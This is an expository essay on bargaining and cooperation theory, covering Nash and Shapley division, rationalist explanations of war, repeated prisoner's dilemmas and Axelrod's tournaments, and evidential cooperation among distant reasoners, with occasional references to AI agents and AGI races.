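Here "equality" means the measure that penalises inequality. Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mismatched pairings, which scored 0.12. When the players swapped measures, the score rose to 0.92. This is probably because each player in the first pairing insisted on the measure that favoured itself, while each player in the second was willing to give the other more than it asked for. If so, differing standards do the most harm when each side's standard suits its own interests, as it often does in politics.

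Being flexible helped, but it let others take advantage. An agent that accepts either measure follows the equality measure whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each side therefore has a reason to be stubborn, but if both are, they may get nothing.

No strategy fully escapes this trade-off. In the concert game, suppose A always insists on Bach and B always insists on Stravinsky. If A's best reply to B is to go along with Stravinsky, A cannot earn more by insisting on Bach than the 2 it would get by giving way. Likewise, B cannot earn more than the 1 it would get by going along with Bach. To do better against stubborn partners, an agent has to give way sometimes, which lets those partners exploit it.

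The games were small, and each agent knew exactly what the other wanted but could not discuss which standard to use. Real negotiators might benefit from discussion, but they also face rivals who hide their preferences. The experiments still show that talks can fail even when both sides are willing to cooperate, so rivals have reason to agree on a standard early or to arrange for failed talks to do less damage.

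### More than two sides

When a deal has three or more sides, some may do better by leaving it as a group. Cooperative game theorists account for this by working out what each possible group could achieve on its own. The calculations are easiest when the sides can transfer value to one another without loss, as they roughly can with money.

One way to divide such gains is the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose A owns a technology, and B and C each own a site where A could use it. A can make 60 with one site and 120 with both, and no one can make anything without A and a site. A adds nothing if it joins first, 60 if it joins second and 120 if it joins last. These cases are equally common, so A gets 60, and B and C get 30 each.

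The core is the set of divisions under which no group could make all its members better off by leaving. The division above is in the core. A and B, for example, get 90 together and could make only 60 as a pair if they left. But some games have an empty core. Suppose any two of three states can seize a region worth 100. The Shapley value gives each state a third, but two of them could take 50 each and leave out the third. The third could then offer one of them 60 to change sides, and such offers could continue without end.

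Tomasik notes that the Shapley value is always in the core if the game is convex, meaning that a party adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it. He doubts that real situations always meet this condition. When the sides cannot transfer value without loss, as with the welfarists and the ecologists, he lists three competing rules for many-sided bargains but does not know which the parties would choose.

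Nash's rule extends easily to many sides, since one can multiply everyone's gains together, but the result may not be stable. In an example of Treutlein's, three parties get 3 each if they all act alone. The first two can help each other a lot and can also help the third, which can do almost nothing for them. Nash's rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the first two could get 5 each by working only with each other, so they would do better to leave. A division of (5, 5, 3) would be stable, though the third party would gain nothing.

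A deal between two parties can also hurt a third. In another of Treutlein's examples, three parties acting alone get 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the other two do for themselves. A deal between all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two could instead pursue a shared aim and get 8 each, leaving the third with 5. If the third party insists on the 15 it gets when everyone acts alone, no stable deal exists. A deal that benefits everyone may therefore fail because two of the parties can get more by working together without the third.

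### One plan for parties with different beliefs

The parties may set up a joint institution or a shared AI system to act for all of them instead of dividing resources. They then need to decide what it should aim for. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, it must maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights. The first condition is that the parties agree on all probabilities. The second is that the institution or system ranks gambles by their expected utility, as a rational individual would. The third is that whenever every party finds one option at least as good as another, it ranks that option at least as high.

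The theorem does not determine the weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them. For instance, a planner would choose Nash's division between the two evenly matched movements if each welfarist point counted about 1.2 times as much as an ecologist point.

Some writers have suggested setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, so that no one counts for more just because of the units used. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than with no deal. In his example, two parties would each get 0 without a deal, but the sum of the rescaled utilities is largest at an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other, so the first party would refuse.

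If the parties disagree about probabilities, there may be no fixed set of weights that is good enough. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) describes Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. An even split is worth 20 to each. But if they instruct the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

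A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits the cake evenly if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives her the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. The colour matters only when her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, and even then one of the two expects less than 27.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal plan must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine later observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 9:1 because Alice had thought this nine times as likely as Bob had, and she gets the whole cake. If they had the same beliefs, their relative weights would not change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

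In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea with a simulated agent on a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other preferred goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first party's relative weight by a quarter, and after eight in a row the agent turned towards goal 1. When the ice was slippery, the first move slipped. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

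Plans like this are bets, and they appeal to both parties only because the parties disagree about the odds. Whatever the true odds, Alice and Bob's bet produces 30 points in total, while an even split produces 40. The bet also gives everything to one side, an outcome many people want a compromise to prevent. Parties who fear a dystopia and are unsure of their own forecasts might therefore want a guaranteed minimum for each side, even if each expects to lose a little.

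Critch also says that being on the Pareto frontier is not enough, since a plan that serves only one party can be there too. The plan must leave each party at least as well off as it would be without a deal (its disagreement point). The parties may lie about their beliefs or alternatives to get better terms, and Critch's result assumes that each already knows what the other believes.

Even when a bet is honest, a party that starts losing it may want to back out. Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the party that wanted goal 2 would expect at each step on the safe ice. This expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away, then fell sharply. From then on, that party would have had little reason to continue with the deal if it could still pull out.

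## Why do rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Wars usually end in a settlement that both sides would have done better to agree on without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. Pointing out that no world government stops states from fighting, or that each side expects to gain more than it loses, doesn't explain why the two sides don't settle beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting.

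### The range of possible deals

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the fighting causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any split that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Every split between those two points is therefore better than war for both.

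If A's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.5 and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, whoever wins, then war is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize. A deal is possible even when one side is much weaker. If *p* is 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1, so B can keep up to a fifth.

The result requires that neither side likes gambling with the prize, that they can divide it finely, and that neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. Fearon also measures each side's losses from fighting relative to what it has at stake, so the same number of deaths counts as a smaller loss for a side that cares more about winning.

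Since deals that both sides prefer to fighting exist under broad conditions, Fearon looks for reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. He finds three: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, commitment problems, and prizes that the sides cannot divide. He thinks the last matters least.

### Private information and bluffing

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, and A can make one demand, which B must either accept or fight over. Each side has an even chance of winning a war. War would do 0.1 of damage to A, but A doesn't know whether it would do 0.05 or 0.3 of damage to B and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.55, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.8, B will accept only if war would do it the greater damage. A then has an even chance of getting 0.8 and an even chance of a war worth 0.4 to it, which averages 0.6. A therefore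 expects to gain more from the larger demand, even though it brings a 50% risk of war.

Whether this war happens depends on something A cannot see. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute meeting them ends in war is effectively random.

A could ask B about its costs, but B would claim they were low whether or not they were, because A would then demand less. Fearon shows that in a model like this one, announcements that require no sacrifice from B change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on standing firm. Many such actions are convincing because they make war more likely.

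In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Germany's leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to make them even if it did not intend to fight. Their foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria, and this may be why Britain did not warn him more firmly until 29 July.

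Rivals may also fight because one side hides its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

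Private information does not fully explain these failures. If rivals often had private information about their military strength, leaders would lower their estimates of their own chances of victory when an opponent refused to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing so. He suggested that the limits of human reasoning may be a more important source of disagreements about strength.

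Powell adds that private information does not explain long wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well. This explanation also fits the late 1930s badly, since Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted and became more willing to fight as it found out. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

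### Deals that one side will later break

A commitment problem can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other. Suppose A and B both want a prize that yields 1 in each of two periods. A war now would decide who gets it in both periods, and any war costs each side 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will fall to 0.1 in the second period.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole yield of 1 in the first period. In the second period, B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will leave A at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

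| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Best peace A can count on | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A binding deal | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides would prefer the binding deal to war. It would give A everything in the first period and 0.4 in the second, leaving B with 0.6. But in the second period B could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 0.6, and both sides know this from the start.

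As Fearon points out, a declining state can have reason to fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans without fighting. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed that it would keep the promise once it was stronger.

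Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the most B can secure by force rises from 0.5 now to 0.8 later, a shift of 0.3, while a war now would waste only 0.2. A would have no reason to attack if its chance of winning fell only to 0.2 instead of 0.1, or if war cost each side 0.15. The rising side can also make an attack less likely by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

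Powell shows that the same condition explains wars that begin because each side wants to strike first. A side that waits gives the advantage to its rival. Suppose two sides have even odds if they attack at the same time, but a side that attacks by surprise wins 65% of the time. If war costs each side 10% of the prize's value, each needs at least 55% of the prize to refrain from attacking, and together they need 110%. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. In 1914 leaders believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until July. The temptation is more likely to shrink the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve.

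Sometimes rivals fight over something that would make whoever holds it more powerful. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. But such a concession makes war unavoidable only if it changes the balance of power a good deal. In one of Powell's models, if fighting destroys a fifth of the territory's value, the concession has to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

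Peace can also be expensive to keep. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that must pay for arms forever may prefer one attempt to remove its rival, even if it is sure deterrence would work. Both states would save money by disarming together, if each could trust the other to stay disarmed.

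### Prizes that the sides cannot divide

A dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. A throne can't be divided, but Fearon points out that states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Two candidates could in principle have alternated as king of Spain, but custom and domestic politics ruled this out. Nationalism has similarly made it harder for leaders to trade territory as princes once did.

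Drawing lots runs into the commitment problem that Powell describes. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) suggests that rivals could run a war simulator they both trusted and give the territory to whichever side won the simulated war. The simulator would settle the odds, but it could not make the loser accept the result.

### Leaders who do not pay for the war

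So far this section has treated each side as one person. But leaders may gain from a war that harms their country, because soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk.

Suppose two equally rich countries have even odds in a war that costs each of them 5% of its wealth, and the winner also takes 20% of the loser's wealth. On average, each country loses 5%. A leader with a bias of 1 takes the same share of the country's gains as of its losses and doesn't want this war, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 does. If one leader is unbiased, their country would pay up to 5% of its wealth for peace, enough to buy off a rival leader with a bias of up to 3. But if both leaders have a bias above 1.5, both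 want to fight and no payment can prevent the war.

Jackson and Morelli find that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if they can make payments and enforce the treaty. They suggest that this may be why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. There are exceptions, since a war can help an elected leader win another term. Citizens may also want a biased leader, because one who is eager to fight can extract larger payments from other countries. In their model, when such payments are possible, at least one of the two countries chooses a biased leader. War can result if the countries are unsure of each other's strength when they choose.

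A leader may also fight to stay in power. In a model of Powell's, whichever faction rules a country needs to give its domestic opponents only a small share of what the country has. Suppose that share is 10%, and the ruling faction has a 40% chance of keeping power if there is no war but a 90% chance if it fights a war and wins. The country has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize. The faction can then expect about 44% of the original prize from war. If the enemy handed over the entire prize peacefully, the faction could expect only 42%, because it would probably soon lose office. Its opponents would promise it a larger share in return for peace, but they could break the promise once they were in power.

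### When the sides differ in values

Fearon's model can show how a conflict of values affects the range of deals, although it does not distinguish between values and interests. Suppose each side values the other's share half as much as its own. Taking one unit from the other side then brings a net gain of only half a unit, so a war that costs 0.1 is as unattractive as one that would otherwise cost 0.2. In the example of shifting power, this difference is enough to prevent war.

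Now suppose each side dislikes what the other would do with the prize, and counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit. Taking one unit from the other side is then worth 1.5 units, so the harm from the same war is only two thirds as large relative to the stakes. With even odds, the range of splits both sides would accept shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.43–0.57, so a smaller misjudgement can put a demand outside it.

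Sides with different values can still gain by trading things they value differently, as in Tomasik's example of stars and planets. They risk conflict when they have opposed aims for the same thing, because they may then refuse the payments and swaps that would normally make it divisible, especially if one side holds it sacred.

Conflicting values probably also worsen the problem of private information. A government can count its rival's tanks more easily than it can tell how much the rival cares about a holy city or a distant people of the same faith. Fearon notes that leaders in crises very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

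Commitment problems are most severe when the winner can lock in its values. If the second period in the earlier example were worth 10 instead of 1, attacking at once would be worth 7.6 to A, while peace would be worth at most 2.1. A side that expects its rival to shape the far future may therefore feel pressure to attack while it can, even though a binding deal would be better for both.

Some motives undermine the assumption that both sides lose by fighting. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, studied wars between states since 1648 and concluded that standing and revenge had caused most of them. A state that wants revenge values the harm it does to its enemy. Suppose two states have even odds of winning a prize worth 1, and one of them values the harm it would do at 0.15 more than its own losses. It would demand at least 0.65 of the prize.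 If the enemy's losses from war would be 0.1, the enemy would concede at most 0.6, so no deal is possible. Standing is also hard to share, since one state can rise in rank only if another falls. The true motive for any war is hard to establish, and leaders often have several, but if Lebow is even partly right, the range of deals both sides would accept may often be narrower than material losses suggest.

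### Would more intelligent rivals avoid war?

Many failures to make a deal involve mistakes. Mann's *Explaining the Irrationality of War* uses a survey of wars from ancient Rome to the present century to question whether decisions for war are rational. Leaders usually make these decisions amid rising tension, which encourages anger and panic. Calmer and more capable parties should make fewer such mistakes.

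*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) rejects a more general argument that intelligence leads to cooperation. According to this argument, one might expect AI systems to learn to cooperate during training, because conflict can be terrible for everyone involved and the ability to cooperate is useful for many different goals.

Clifton describes abilities that could strengthen this argument. Advanced AI systems might be able to make more credible commitments than people can, modify themselves, and predict one another in detail. In the example of shifting power, suppose B could alter itself so that it would never demand more than 0.6 in the second period, and A could inspect the change. The binding deal would then be possible, and A would have no reason to attack.

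Baumann replies that cooperation is a separate skill that doesn't automatically come with being good at other things. He points to humanity's failure to avoid wars, but this evidence is weak because, as Mann argues, people often choose war irrationally. Fearon's model is better evidence because even perfectly rational sides can end up fighting in it. A more intelligent B would understand exactly why A was about to attack and still be unable to make a believable promise. B might see through A's bluffs more easily, but A might also bluff better.

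Intelligence does not guarantee good motives either. Baumann lists malevolent preferences and differing ideas of fairness among the possible causes of conflict. A brilliant leader with a high political bias would still want war, and might be better at starting one. Baumann also credits police, courts and strong social norms with the great fall in violence within modern societies, which suggests that enforcement matters more than intelligence. Intelligent parties could build such institutions, but they would first have to agree on who controlled them.

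The new abilities that Clifton describes could also be dangerous, because a party that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each driver wants to do it first. Clifton warns that AI systems or their operators might similarly race to commit themselves first, and if two of them committed to incompatible demands at the same moment, neither could back down.

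Transparency might help, since a state that watches its rival could discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But transparency also makes threats more effective, because an irreversible commitment not to back down can only influence a rival who can see it. Intelligent rivals are therefore more likely to avoid war if they can inspect each other before either has locked in its demands.

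## What keeps cooperation going when no one can enforce it?

Rivals often keep agreements that no court or police force could enforce. They usually do so because they expect to meet again, and a side that cheats may lose the other's future cooperation. That reason disappears if one side can win so completely that it will never need the other again. Some writers think people who reason alike should cooperate even if they never meet.

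### Repeated games

Suppose two players face the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *d* be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It is below 1 because players may be impatient and the game may end. If a player cares equally about every round, but each round has a 10% chance of being the last, *d* is 0.9.

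Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. The threat of ending cooperation for good is therefore enough to keep both players cooperating if the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

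This works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they know, both defect in that round because there is no future cooperation to lose. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Hostility between the players makes cooperation harder to sustain. For any prisoner's dilemma, *d* must be at least the one-round gain from cheating divided by the gap between the cheater's payoff and the payoff when both cheat. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or ½. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of the Emacs and Vi booths is also a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the fair takes place every year. If each group cared only about its own sign-ups, it would get 25 by leaving the organising to the other, 20 if both helped and 15 if neither did. Next year's fair would then have to count at least half as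 much as this year's. Because each group also dislikes the other's sign-ups, these payoffs fall to 20, 10 and 7.5, and next year's fair has to count at least 80% as much as this year's.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because many of them knew it before anyone published it. If the players can see what the others do and are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more on average than that player could secure with everyone else against it.

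Repeated play makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it or determine who benefits, because the theorem allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. Both players defecting forever is still an equilibrium. In another, B always cooperates while A defects every other round, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. A averages 4 per round and B only 1.5, but B goes along because permanent defection would give it 1. (This requires *d* to be at least about 0.85.) In larger groups, the threat of punishment can sustain rules that everyone hates, as in Alexander's society of electric shocks.

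### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which strategies do well in practice, so he held a tournament between computer programs. He recruited entrants mainly from game theory experts (Axelrod, 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). They sent in 14 programs, and he added one that moved at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the programs met in a round robin of 200-round games, which he ran five times to make the scores more reliable.

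The winner, tit-for-tat, was also the simplest entry. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod-Python's *overview of strategies* credits it to Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod then held a second tournament, which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could design their programs to exploit them, but tit-for-tat won again.

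Tomasik repeats the usual lessons from these results. A player should never defect first, should answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and should not try to do better than its partner or be too clever. He recommends that people who want to reduce suffering offer cooperation first and withdraw it for a time if others don't return it.

The tournaments are stronger evidence for these general lessons than for tit-for-tat itself. Tit-for-tat's success depended on the payoffs, on which other programs took part and on how Axelrod measured success. It never defects more often than its partner, so it can never outscore its partner in a single game. If Axelrod had ranked programs by games won, it would have scored zero. It won the tournaments because it scored well on average against many different programs.

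### Errors, forgiveness and extortion

Unlike the programs in these games, real rivals make mistakes and misread each other. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident. The other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. A further mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In the long run they average only 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. Players who punish defection permanently do worse still, because one accident ends their cooperation for good.

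A more generous player sometimes cooperates after the other has defected. Too much generosity invites cheating, but patient players can forgive up to a third of defections without giving each other a reason to cheat. Defecting once gains a player 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If its partner then retaliates, it loses 3 in the next round, because it gets 0 instead of 3. A two-in-three chance of retaliation is therefore enough to cancel the gain. Pairs who forgive at this rate soon recover from accidents. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a generous strategy of this kind could take over a simulated population of players who sometimes make errors.

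Some strategies exploit a partner's willingness to cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores. In one of their strategies, the extortioner cooperates 11 times in 13 after both have cooperated, half the time after only the partner has defected, and 7 times in 26 after only the extortioner has defected. It never cooperates after both have defected. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average exceeds 1, the score for mutual defection, by three times as much as the partner's does. The partner does best by always cooperating, which gives it about 1.9 a round and the extortioner about 3.7.

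The partner can still refuse to cooperate. If it always defects, both players get 1 point a round, so the partner loses about 0.9 points by refusing and the extortioner loses about 2.7. A partner that deals with many others may gain in the long run from a reputation for refusing. Extortioners also do badly against each other, because they end up defecting forever. The strategy therefore works best when partners adapt to it and the player rarely meets other extortioners.

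### Contests that end the game

Retaliation deters cheating only if the cheated side survives to retaliate. Tomasik describes the race to control the first AGI as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because the winner could impose its values without facing retaliation in a later round.

In the repeated game, the incentive to cooperate can disappear if defecting might remove a rival for good. Suppose defecting has a chance *q* of doing so, after which the defector gets 5 in every later round. If the attempt fails, both sides defect from then on and get 1 per round. Defecting is worth 5 + *d*(1 + 4*q*)/(1 − *d*), so cooperating is at least as good only if *d* is at least 1/(2(1 − *q*)).

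| Chance that defecting removes the rival | How much the next round must count |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% or more | No amount is enough |

Patience normally supports cooperation, but above 50% it has the opposite effect, because a side that cares more about the future also cares more about winning it outright. The model leaves out the chance that a failed attempt would ruin the attacker, which would make defecting less tempting, and each side's fear that the other will strike first, which would make it more tempting.

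Tomasik points out that even a race for AGI has many intermediate steps at which rivals can cooperate or defect, such as when they expand their resources. These steps help sustain cooperation while the decisive step is distant or hard to identify. If both sides can foresee it, they are like players who know which round is last, and their earlier cooperation may break down too. To prevent this, they would need to make binding commitments before the decisive step or ensure that the loser keeps enough power to have influence.

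### Helping rivals when it is cheap

Most groups with different values will keep dealing with each other. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on being nice to other value systems, Tomasik proposes that such a group should help other value systems when it can do them a lot of good with little sacrifice, and should forgo small gains that would seriously harm them. The case for helping is stronger the more powerful the others are, and the group should stop helping if they act against its own values.

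He gives several arguments for the rule, each of which he considers weak on its own. Some depend on how others will respond. Wronged groups don't usually go away, and people tend to feel gratitude and loyalty even when they have nothing more to gain, which makes them more reliable partners than if they only calculated their own advantage. A group also benefits from a reputation for fairness. Each act of cooperation strengthens a wider norm, and norms can influence even states. In the 1980s and 1990s, many formerly reluctant governments joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, apparently in part because joining had become the proper thing to do.

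Another argument for cooperation applies even if no one returns the favour. Tomasik argues that people would think differently about values as well as facts if they had grown up in each other's place, so what others value is some evidence of what one would value after more reflection. He treats this argument as minor because he thinks the case for cooperation holds without it.

The stronger arguments for cooperating apply only when others can see what a group does. Tomasik still advises against cheating in secret, because one slip could destroy the group's reputation and its deception may show in ways it doesn't notice. He admits that this advice involves a little faith.

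It is less clear how much a group should give up to help others. If it were certain that they would return the favour, it should help whenever they gain more than it loses, because they could make up its loss and share the remaining gain. In practice, they may not return the favour, because they didn't notice it or assumed that the group helped because it liked their cause. If the group loses 1 unit by doing a favour and gains 5 when one is returned, it comes out ahead on average as long as others return more than one favour in five.

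Tomasik thinks niceness sometimes fails. His example is President Obama, who he thinks repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing in return. When that happens, he says, a group has to go on the offensive. But it is hard to tell when it has happened, because each side sees its own concessions more clearly than the other's. Both sides can believe they are only retaliating, like two tit-for-tat players after an accidental defection. Cooperation is also harder to restore in large groups, where withdrawing help from one cheat may hurt everyone else.

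### Cooperating with people one will never meet

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that similar reasoners should cooperate even in a game they play only once. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates the argument with a game in which twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without talking to each other. Each C reply earns the other 19 players $2 each, and each D reply earns the player who sent it $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

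If the other 19 were exact copies of one player, she could be sure that they would reply as she did, so she would be choosing between $38 and $5. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality. The same reasoning can also apply to players who are imperfect copies. If her replying C raises the probability that each of the others does too by *q*, she gives up $5 and can expect an extra $38 × *q* from them. She does better to reply C if *q* is more than about 13 percentage points.

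When Hofstadter put a version of this dilemma to 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated. Some of the six had other reasons for cooperating. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

Oesterheld applies the argument to the whole universe, which many physicists think is vast or infinite. If so, it probably contains many beings who reason as people on Earth do but have different values and are too far away ever to make contact. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, worth 1 to her, or create a thriving society, worth 100 to people elsewhere with other values. Someone far away cares mainly about art and lives where interesting things are plentiful but suffering is common and easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each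 can take her own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

### Objections to cooperating without contact

The most basic objection comes from causal decision theory, under which people should judge an act only by what it causes. A player's reply has no effect on her copies, and whatever they do, she gets more by defecting. Under evidential decision theory, she should also consider what her reply is evidence for, and so should cooperate. Philosophers lean towards the causal view. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle roughly equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and about 20% gave the other answer.

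Oesterheld replies that even a causal decision theorist who knew she would be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating, because that would cause all the copies to cooperate. This shows that causal reasoners can regret their own theory, but as he acknowledges, it gives them no reason to help distant strangers who are not copied from them. No experiment can settle the dispute, because if someone cooperates with her copy and both do well, a causal theorist can still say that the copy would have cooperated anyway.

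A second objection is that real people are not similar enough. Oesterheld largely accepts this for people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. In his example, a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs. Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma fit this pattern in one respect, because people defected less often when they didn't know the other player's choice. They defected 63% of the time when told nothing, compared with 97% when told that the other had defected and 84% when told that the other had cooperated. Those who weren't told may have treated their own choice as evidence of the other's, although psychologists usually attribute the result to irrationality.

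Oesterheld's answer for the wider universe relies on the large number of agents in it. If a billion distant agents each become one percentage point more likely to cooperate when someone here does, that person can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. But the one-point increase is an assumption, and nobody has a way to measure it.

The third objection is that nobody knows what distant beings value. Oesterheld replies that people don't know how common their own values are either, and since values vary widely on Earth, they have no reason to assume that theirs are the most widespread. People could also help without this knowledge, for example by making sure that future AI systems, which may understand other beings' values much better, are willing to cooperate in this way. The reply is less helpful to someone who has to decide what to do now. It also doesn't apply to beings who care only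 about their own region of the universe, since nothing anyone does here could benefit them.

Treutlein's bargaining model shows how much this uncertainty matters. Each agent knows its own values and situation but can only assign probabilities to those of others. Suppose two kinds of agent have equal resources, and spending on either kind's aims has square-root returns. If each agent thinks half of the others are of the other kind, the best even-handed deal leaves everyone about 41% better off. If each thinks only a quarter are, the gain is about 5%. The gain shrinks this much because agents give less to the other kind and expect fewer agents to give to them. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains shrink less.

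Treutlein also shows that if agents treat their own actions as evidence of what others will do, any outcome that everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium can be an equilibrium. As with the folk theorem, many outcomes qualify, so he uses Nash's rule to pick one.

### From theory to practical rules

An ideal reasoner would work out the values of every cooperator in the universe and maximise a weighted sum of them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor says that people should not even attempt this, and suggests simpler steps:

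- Consider only value systems found on Earth, giving more weight to those with more numerous and influential supporters who take the idea seriously. Then correct for accidents of history that made some of them common.
- Ask supporters of each value system which projects matter most to them.
- Change projects so that they help more value systems and harm fewer, and give extra weight to any that lose out.
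- Work mainly on what one can do better than other cooperators, and watch for cheap ways to help everyone else. One could, for example, spend an hour a month on a value system picked at random.

Gloor worries most about what he calls "superrationalizing", in which people think they are following an impartial rule when their own interests are guiding them. Suppose the supporters of a popular value system adopt the rule "do whatever helps the most value systems". This rule favours them, even though it sounds fair, and people with rare or complicated values may get nothing from it. Those people would choose a different rule, so the first group cannot treat its own choice as evidence that they will choose the same way, and it would not get the benefits it expected.

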